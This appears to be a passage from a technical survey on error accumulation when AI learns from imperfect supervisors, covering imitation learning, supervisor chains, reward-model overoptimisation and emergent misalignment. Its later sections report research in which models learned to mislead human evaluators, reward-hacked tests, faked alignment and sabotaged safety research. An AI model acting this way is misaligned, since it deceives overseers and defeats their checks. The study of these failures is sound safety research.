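The supervisor in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of every action, so its advice was good wherever the student got stuck. A human supervisor may give worse advice in those situations. DAgger reduces the shift between training and use by making the supervisor label unfamiliar situations. In the chained bound, this lowers d(Q,T) but can raise d(P,Q) and the supervisor's error. Suppose a programmer who writes clean code errs on 2% of decisions in their own projects and on 30% in a half-broken project that an agent has left behind. If DAgger trains a student to copy the programmer perfectly in both, the student no longer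 amplifies the programmer's errors, but it still errs on 30% of decisions in the broken project.

The number u has the same weakness. It is small only if the supervisor can recover from the student's mistakes, and a supervisor who doesn't understand the broken project may not be able to.

### When length matters less

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary imitation can avoid the quadratic growth if the student trains with log loss, the usual loss for language models. They bound the chance that the student departs from the supervisor at any point in a run, whereas the older analysis starts from a per-step error rate. If the supervisor always acts the same way in the same situation, moving from Q to T does not change this chance, because the student's and supervisor's runs are identical until the first departure.

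Let m be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of possible students and R the highest total reward a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ,

supervisor's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

With 1,000 possible students, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward, R grows linearly with the number of steps n, and so does the limit on the loss.

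This is compatible with the older bound, which takes the per-step error rate ε as given. If ε is fixed, a departure becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Under the conditions Foster and colleagues assume, longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same rule, so the student makes fewer errors per step.

The result assumes that one of the possible students matches the supervisor exactly and that the student uses the same parameters at every step. The quadratic growth can return if the student learns a separate rule for each step or if the supervisor acts partly at random. With a partly random supervisor and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with n², even if the student can represent the supervisor. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the student's performance under log loss again gets worse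 with length when no possible student matches the supervisor.

Human supervisors probably violate these conditions, because people are inconsistent and use knowledge that does not appear in the recording. Still, Foster and colleagues found that errors did not grow with task length in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and grew little in text generation, although the text results were less clear.

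### When length matters more

When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially. A student never reproduces an angle exactly, so it departs from the supervisor at the first step, and the chance of a departure is no longer a useful measure. The size of the error depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, it is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

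Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a student's small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where disturbances die out both on their own and under the supervisor's control. Like the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, the proof uses two possible worlds. Each world has its own system and its own supervisor, and each supervisor's behaviour would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations are not enough to determine which world the student is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any smooth, deterministic student that imitates the demonstrations well destabilises one of the two systems, and its errors then grow exponentially.

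In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation did worse in the long run than taking random actions or no action. Both alternatives led to larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up.

The theorem does not cover students that commit to several actions at a time or that randomise in a way that depends on the situation. Both are common in robotics, and both reduced the error in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops these remedies further. But if the system itself may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the error.

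### Language-model agents

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. However, their earlier mistakes stay in their context, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Telling the model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

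A larger model may not solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that errors in the history cause further errors regardless of model size, but not when the models reason before they answer. The tasks were very simple, a dictionary lookup and a running sum, so the result may not hold for agents whose mistakes are harder to notice. The same paper reports that the running sum failed over many turns but a written counter did not. Each turn of the sum required a lookup and a two-digit addition, while the counter only went up by one. Small differences in the error rate per step can therefore matter a great deal over a long task.

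Researchers have begun to apply DAgger's idea to such agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a task and an expert model takes over partway through, which produces demonstrations of how to continue from the student's position. Li, Qiang and colleagues trained agents on software tasks in a similar way in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). Their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3% of the tasks, more than representative published systems twice its size, and their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8%. The published systems differ in more than the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate DAgger's effect. Both methods depend on the teacher knowing how to continue from the student's position, and this assumption is the most likely to fail when the teacher is weaker than the student.

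### Students that teach the next student

Errors can also build up across models. An old idea in alignment is to have people train a model slightly more capable than themselves, have that model train a more capable one, and so on. Every supervisor in such a chain is imperfect, and all but the first learned from another imperfect supervisor.

The best-developed theory of such chains concerns gradual shifts. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start with a model trained on correct labels and a series of unlabelled datasets, each slightly different from the one before. The model labels the first dataset, a new model trains on those labels and labels the second, and so on. One test used American yearbook photographs, with labels for 1905 to 1935 and a target of 1969 to 1973. Another used handwritten digits that rotated gradually by up to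 60 degrees. These are the accuracies on the target:

| Method | Yearbook photographs | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Kumar and colleagues study linear classifiers that keep most examples at least a certain distance, the margin, from the boundary. They assume that every dataset has a good classifier of this kind, that label frequencies stay fixed, and that no example moves further than the margin in one step. Let r be the largest movement divided by the margin. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, the loss after k steps is at most

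(2 / (1 − r))ᵏ⁺¹ · (original loss)

The 2 in this factor comes from applying the triangle inequality twice. The best classifier disagrees with the old model's labels by at most the labels' error plus its own, and the new model fits those labels at least as well as the best classifier does. The new model's error is therefore at most twice the labels' error plus the best classifier's error. The rest of the factor accounts for examples that moved towards the decision boundary. Even when the shifts are tiny, the bound guarantees nothing after nine steps for a model with an original loss of 0.1%.

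Kumar and colleagues show that this bound is not just loose by constructing a sequence in which the loss doubles about every two steps until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Without any shift, the loss grows at most linearly. But if each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, and these distributions move slowly, a model that starts close to the best classifier recovers the best one at every step, and no error builds up.

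The kind of small shift matters too. Kumar and colleagues changed the digit experiment so that, instead of rotating the images gradually, each dataset replaced another 5% of upright images with fully rotated ones. Neighbouring datasets were still very similar by the L1 distance in the first error bound, yet accuracy on the target was 33.5%, no better than without the intermediate datasets. The method works when each image changes a little, because the old model then labels most of the changed images correctly.

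Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with a linear one. They assume that neither a model's output nor the loss can change abruptly when the input or label changes slightly. The loss of any fixed model then changes by at most a constant times the distance between two datasets, where distance means how far one has to move the examples, labels included, to turn one dataset into the other. The loss after k steps is at most

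original loss + constant · (k · average distance per step + k/√N)

plus smaller terms, where N is the number of examples per dataset. If each step adds one percentage point, a loss of 0.1% becomes 9.1% after nine steps.

However, the linear bound does not explain why gradual self-training works. Under the same assumptions, even without self-training, the original model's loss on the target is at most its original loss plus a constant times the total distance. The single-step result is also two-sided, so with no shift and unlimited data, the new model's loss must equal the old one's. Under these assumptions, a chain therefore cannot accumulate errors or corrections.

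The bound suggests a trade-off in the number of steps, since too many accumulate sampling error and too few may leave large jumps between them. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error fell and then rose as they added steps.

### Two chains in chess

In both of the following experiments, the puzzles come from one distribution and the model size changes along the chain. Since PGR on chess puzzles was highest when supervisor and student were close in size, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate-sized models between the weakest supervisor and the largest student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off.

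A made-up example shows why small steps can help. Suppose the supervisor is 40% accurate, and three larger models would reach 50%, 60% and 70% with correct labels. If PGR is 10% across the whole gap, training the largest model directly gives 43%. If each model instead trains the next largest and PGR is 40% at every step, the chain gives 44%, then 50.4%, then 58.2%. With a PGR of 10% at every step, the chain would reach 45.6%. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements from chaining on language tasks and none in reward modelling. They expected this, because a larger gap between supervisor and student did not lower PGR on those tasks.

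Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a longer chain of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used a trust function at each link to discard labels that were probably wrong. The first teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. These are the accuracies of three of its successors:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels from the 0.6B teacher | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
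| Unfiltered chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels from the 0.6B teacher | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

With filtering, the chain's advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. Without filtering, the advantage was 3.1, 0.5 and then 1.0 points, so it did not grow, but errors did not accumulate either.

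The students in the last row trained on the same number of puzzles, but unselected ones, so their score is not an upper limit. When the researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the 0.6B teacher and corrected the few wrong labels, the 14B student scored 43.6%, about the same as with the uncorrected labels. Most of the advantage over correct labels therefore came from the choice of puzzles. Choosing easier puzzles was not enough, since a random selection of the same difficulty gave 35.9%.

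This chain also uses correct labels at every step, because each new teacher needs a trust function trained on puzzles with known solutions. Those puzzles came from the same collection as the ones the teacher labelled, which is the easiest setting for a trust function. The chain experiment covers one task and one family of models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested only single steps in the OLMo2 family, where the largest student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

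### What makes gains accumulate

The disagreement identity applies to each link of a chain. With two labels and a fixed test distribution, the last student's error is the first teacher's error plus the sum of D(1 − 2ρ) over all links, where D is how often a student disagrees with its teacher and ρ is the share of those disagreements that are corrections. A link lowers the error if most of its disagreements are corrections and raises it if most are new mistakes. Further gains become harder as teachers improve, because a more accurate teacher leaves fewer wrong labels to correct.

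A student also needs some source of information that its teacher lacked. In the linear setting of Li and Cai, training removes the errors that the student cannot represent. A second student with the same features can represent every error that remains, so it copies them all. In the chess experiments, each student was larger than its teacher and could use more of what it had learned in pretraining. The filtered chain also had known solutions at each link. In gradual self-training, the information comes from the data when the classes form separate clusters, since the gap between the clusters shows where the boundary should be. Kumar and colleagues found that the student must be regularized to use this information. Without regularization, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8%, because a model can fit its own labels perfectly without changing.

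A chain of AI supervisors would need a similar source at every link. Tests provide one for programs, and a computer proof checker provides one for proofs written in a form it can check. For judgements such as whether a research plan is safe, people could check a sample of the disagreements between the first teacher and the first student to see which is usually right. At later links, the disagreements would increasingly concern work that people cannot judge, and they would have no direct way to tell whether the chain was still correcting errors or adding them.

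## Reward models under optimisation

Training against a reward model moves a system away from familiar data and toward cases the reward model gets wrong. A coding agent's mistakes also move it away from its training data, but more or less haphazardly.

A reward model is a student whose supervisors are the people who compare pairs of chatbot answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Q is the distribution of the chatbot's answers before this training, and T is the distribution afterwards. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates confident answers. This barely reduces its accuracy on Q if most answers there are about equally confident. But confidence raises the score, so training makes the chatbot more confident, and the reward model overrates many of the answers in T.

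Optimising a chatbot against a reward model produces a covariate shift, because the distribution of answers changes while the true reward for a given answer stays the same. Unlike images from a new scanner, which may or may not fall where a model is inaccurate, the optimised chatbot's answers fall disproportionately where the reward model's scores are too high.

### How much the error can grow

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original chatbot gives answer x, and π(x) the probability after optimisation. The error e(x) is the score minus the true reward, and ē is its mean under π₀. Then

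E_π(e) − E_π₀(e) = E_π₀[ (π/π₀ − 1)(e − ē) ]

Subtracting ē changes nothing, because π/π₀ − 1 averages zero under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

change in mean error ≤ √( χ² · Var(e) ), where χ² = E_π₀(π/π₀ − 1)²

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and Var(e) is the variance of the error among the original chatbot's answers.

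The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the original answers that score below a given answer. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, best-of-n gives that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the original chatbot does. Since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of this ratio averages n²/(2n − 1), and

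χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an equivalent formula. For n = 16, χ² is 256/31 − 1 = 7.26. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of 16 answers can change the mean error by at most 0.5 × √7.26 = 1.35.

The actual change is often much smaller. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The gain in score then splits in proportion to their variances, so 80% of it is true reward. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the average score by 1.97, of which 1.58 is true reward and 0.39 is error. The increase in error can reach the limit of 1.35 only if the error is nearly constant over most answers and rises steeply among the highest-scoring ones.

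One advantage of this bound over Theorem 2 is that Var(e), unlike the joint error λ, requires correct labels only for the original chatbot's answers, which people may find easier to judge. However, a few rare, large errors can make up most of the variance, and a small sample will probably miss them.

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

Developers usually limit the KL divergence instead. This is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the optimised chatbot's answers. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. If the tails of the error are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then by Mroueh's argument the mean error can change by at most σ√(2·KL). For σ = 0.5 and n = 16, this limit is 0.96, which is tighter than 1.35.

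The assumption about tails matters because making a rare answer common adds much less to the KL divergence than to χ². Suppose the original chatbot gives a certain answer once in a million responses, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A chatbot with a KL divergence of 1.84 could give this answer 16.5% of the time, adding 165 points to the mean error. A chatbot with a χ² of 7.26 could give it at most 0.27% of the time, adding 2.7 points. Best-of-16 sampling has both of these divergences but would give the answer at most 16 times in a million, so two chatbots with the same KL divergence can differ about 10,000-fold in how often they give an overrated answer.

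*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that, under a fixed limit on χ², the highest probability an answer can reach shrinks in proportion to √δ as its original probability δ falls. Under a fixed limit on KL, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors there are policies with an arbitrarily high score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence that are no better than the original. (A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, here the chatbot. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The proof raises the probability of errors above some threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean score. For example, let errors above t have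 an original probability of 1/t³, and let c = 10:

| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | one in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 |

In both rows, the mean score rises by about 10 or more, although at least 99% of the answers are no better or worse than before. As t grows, KL goes to zero and χ² goes to infinity, so a limit on χ² would rule these policies out. But the χ² bound also has a condition, which is that the errors must have finite variance. If errors above t had a probability of 1/t², their variance would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

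The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. When errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence does keep the error small. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They found mostly light tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but 16,000 texts are too few to reveal much about one-in-a-million errors. Capping the score removes heavy tails in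 the strict sense, but it can still leave large finite errors, such as the 1,000-point error in the earlier example.

### The curves of 2022 and later tests

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot from the GPT-3 series against each proxy.

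The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With z = √KL and a starting score of 0, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: z(α − βz)
- Reinforcement learning: z(α − β ln z)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4, or about 148 samples, and falls back to zero at a KL of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

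Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers moving outside the data the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two.

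Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should help. If α and β stay the same after each retraining, splitting the optimisation into k equal rounds adds βz·ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The experiment leaves out human error, because the gold model is right by definition.

Later work finds the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted well and about equally, so the data support the pattern more than either formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern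 as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

The most direct update is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much a given number of comparisons, M, can improve a chatbot. In their model, the true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. However one uses the comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

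σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Once the data are the limiting factor, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and more data raise it very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse. These tests cover the height of the peak but not the 2022 formulas for the decline after it.

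### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared bound suggests a penalty to use in training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between score and true reward under the original policy. Measure both in standard deviations. The part of the score that a linear relationship with the true reward leaves unexplained has variance 1 − r², and applying the bound to that part gives

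gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

If scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of 16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations. With r = 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.66. If r is below about 0.76, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the score rewarded average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's entry ramps so that the traffic already on it could move faster. In a diabetes simulator, the score gave too much weight to saving money on insulin. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

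| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as for actions |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as for actions |

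Having some penalty mattered far more than the choice of divergence. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL results across five runs (0.27). The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which one can find only by measuring the true reward.

In the diabetes simulator, it mattered more whether the penalty covered the situations the policy reached. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Such errors accumulate just as an imitating agent's errors do over a long task. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

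### Labelling the answers that training will favour

A penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the errors. One can also try to correct the errors first, but labels on ordinary answers may miss them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with language models as judges, which many developers now use in place of reward models.

In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered quiz questions after a user expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The same model served as the judge, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with correct ones wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on answers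 that were already right.

Their alternative, envelope sampling, first computes which outputs a model optimised against the flawed judge would produce. It then draws outputs for labelling from that model, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. In the quiz, half of the labels went to wrong answers, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

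The judge's flaw in the quiz was deliberate. A second experiment, on clinical notes, is closer to practice. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge gave credit for vital signs such as blood pressure even when the note had invented them. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the note writer against the revised judge:

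| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

If 1.6% of ordinary notes have this fault, a random sample of eight has about a 12% chance of including at least one. This rarity also makes Var(e) hard to estimate. The main caveat is that GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician, supplied the labels and quality scores. Envelope sampling improved quality by only 0.007 over no optimisation, so most of its benefit here was avoiding harm.

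### People judging optimised answers

Labels on optimised answers help only if the people who supply them are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people still judge such answers accurately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code.

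The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it had these effects on the evaluators:

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
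|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed cannot explain the increase. The trained models invented more convincing evidence from the stories and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones.

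In the 2022 experiments, the gold model stayed correct however far the chatbot moved. Here, the same shift also made the human supervisors less accurate. A reward model that learns from people can share their weaknesses, and an answer that exploits a shared weakness gets both a high score from the reward model and approval from the people checking it.

It is doubtful how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined that paper's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the story. About a third of the programming prompts were also incomplete.

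Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain the original result.

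Both results fit the chi-squared analysis. Answering correctly was an effective way to raise the score with the full stories, but nearly all of the available gain came from persuasion without them. So the original setup is a poor guide to RLHF on tasks that the reward model can check, but it resembles oversight of work that supervisors cannot check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether evaluators would still approve more wrong answers after training with the full stories.

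## Narrow wrong labels that change behaviour broadly

In the earlier cases, mistakes stayed within one kind of task. For instance, a reward model that overrates confident answers produces an overconfident chatbot. But wrong labels for one task can also change what a language model does on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. In this work, a "misaligned" answer means one that is malicious, deceptive or dangerous.

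*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The paper reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

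*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two controls had no such effect. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is more informative because its answers contain the same kind of flaw and only the reason for the request differs.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. The often-cited rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). That paper reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another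 study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%. An overall rate also doesn't show which behaviours got worse, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that these differed considerably between models with similar rates.

### What the bound allows

Let the source be coding requests labelled with insecure code, and the target be general questions labelled with acceptable answers. The student fits its labels, so its source error is close to zero. The joint error λ is also close to zero, because a single model could write insecure code and answer everything else well. Schreiber and Goldstein nearly produced such a model. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding and showed no significant misalignment.

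The divergence d is as large as it can be. Compare this narrow model with a broad one that writes the same insecure code and is malicious in every conversation. The two agree on every coding request and disagree on every question, so d = 2 and

ε_T(s) ≤ 0 + ½ · 2 + 0 = 1

The narrow model, the broad model and every model in between satisfy this bound, so it gives no information about which one training will produce.

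The three terms don't account for the result of the educational control. Giving an educational reason in each request changes none of them, yet it removed the effect on the questions Betley and colleagues asked.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered those questions well, so this is negative transfer. It would also be amplification if the supervisor were a careless programmer who writes insecure code but does not praise Nazis.

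A different measure of distance does predict where misalignment appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. They measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Closer prompts got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. Because the source labels are bad, prompts close to the source get more of the bad behaviour, whereas a small distance is normally reassuring.

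### How many wrong examples it takes

In the original experiment, every training answer was insecure. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied the share of bad answers. They first showed that wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects has the same effect as insecure code. They then mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples, and found that mild misalignment appeared with 25% incorrect answers for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code.

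Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found GPT-4o more tolerant of wrong data. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the data were wrong, and in coding they saw almost none at any share they tested. Their paper is inconsistent about whether accuracy within the field suffers when 10% to 25% of the data are wrong.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose even when only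 5% of the training answers were wrong and measured misalignment was still zero.

Reversing the effect took little data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

This recovery may be less complete than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) observed a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments and traced most of it to differences in answer length. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then did well on standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the original training data.

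Mixing the chat examples in from the start had a similar result. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Python-string prompt, 20% insecure code | Python-string prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python-string prompt even when only 5% of the data were insecure code. The chat examples rule out a model that is malicious everywhere, because it would fit them badly, but not one that is malicious only when a prompt resembles the coding data. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment under ordinary prompts at lower shares of incorrect answers. Their correct and incorrect answers came from the same field, so the model could not easily use the prompt to separate them.

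### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to do this can change a model's other behaviour. They told models about several such hacks, either in training documents or in the prompt, and then trained the models by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the hacks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

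The supervisor here is a set of tests that wrongly passes the hacked programs. The bound's terms are much the same as for insecure code, because a single model could cheat on tests and behave well everywhere else. Replications in 2026 differ on whether training produces that model or a broadly misaligned one.

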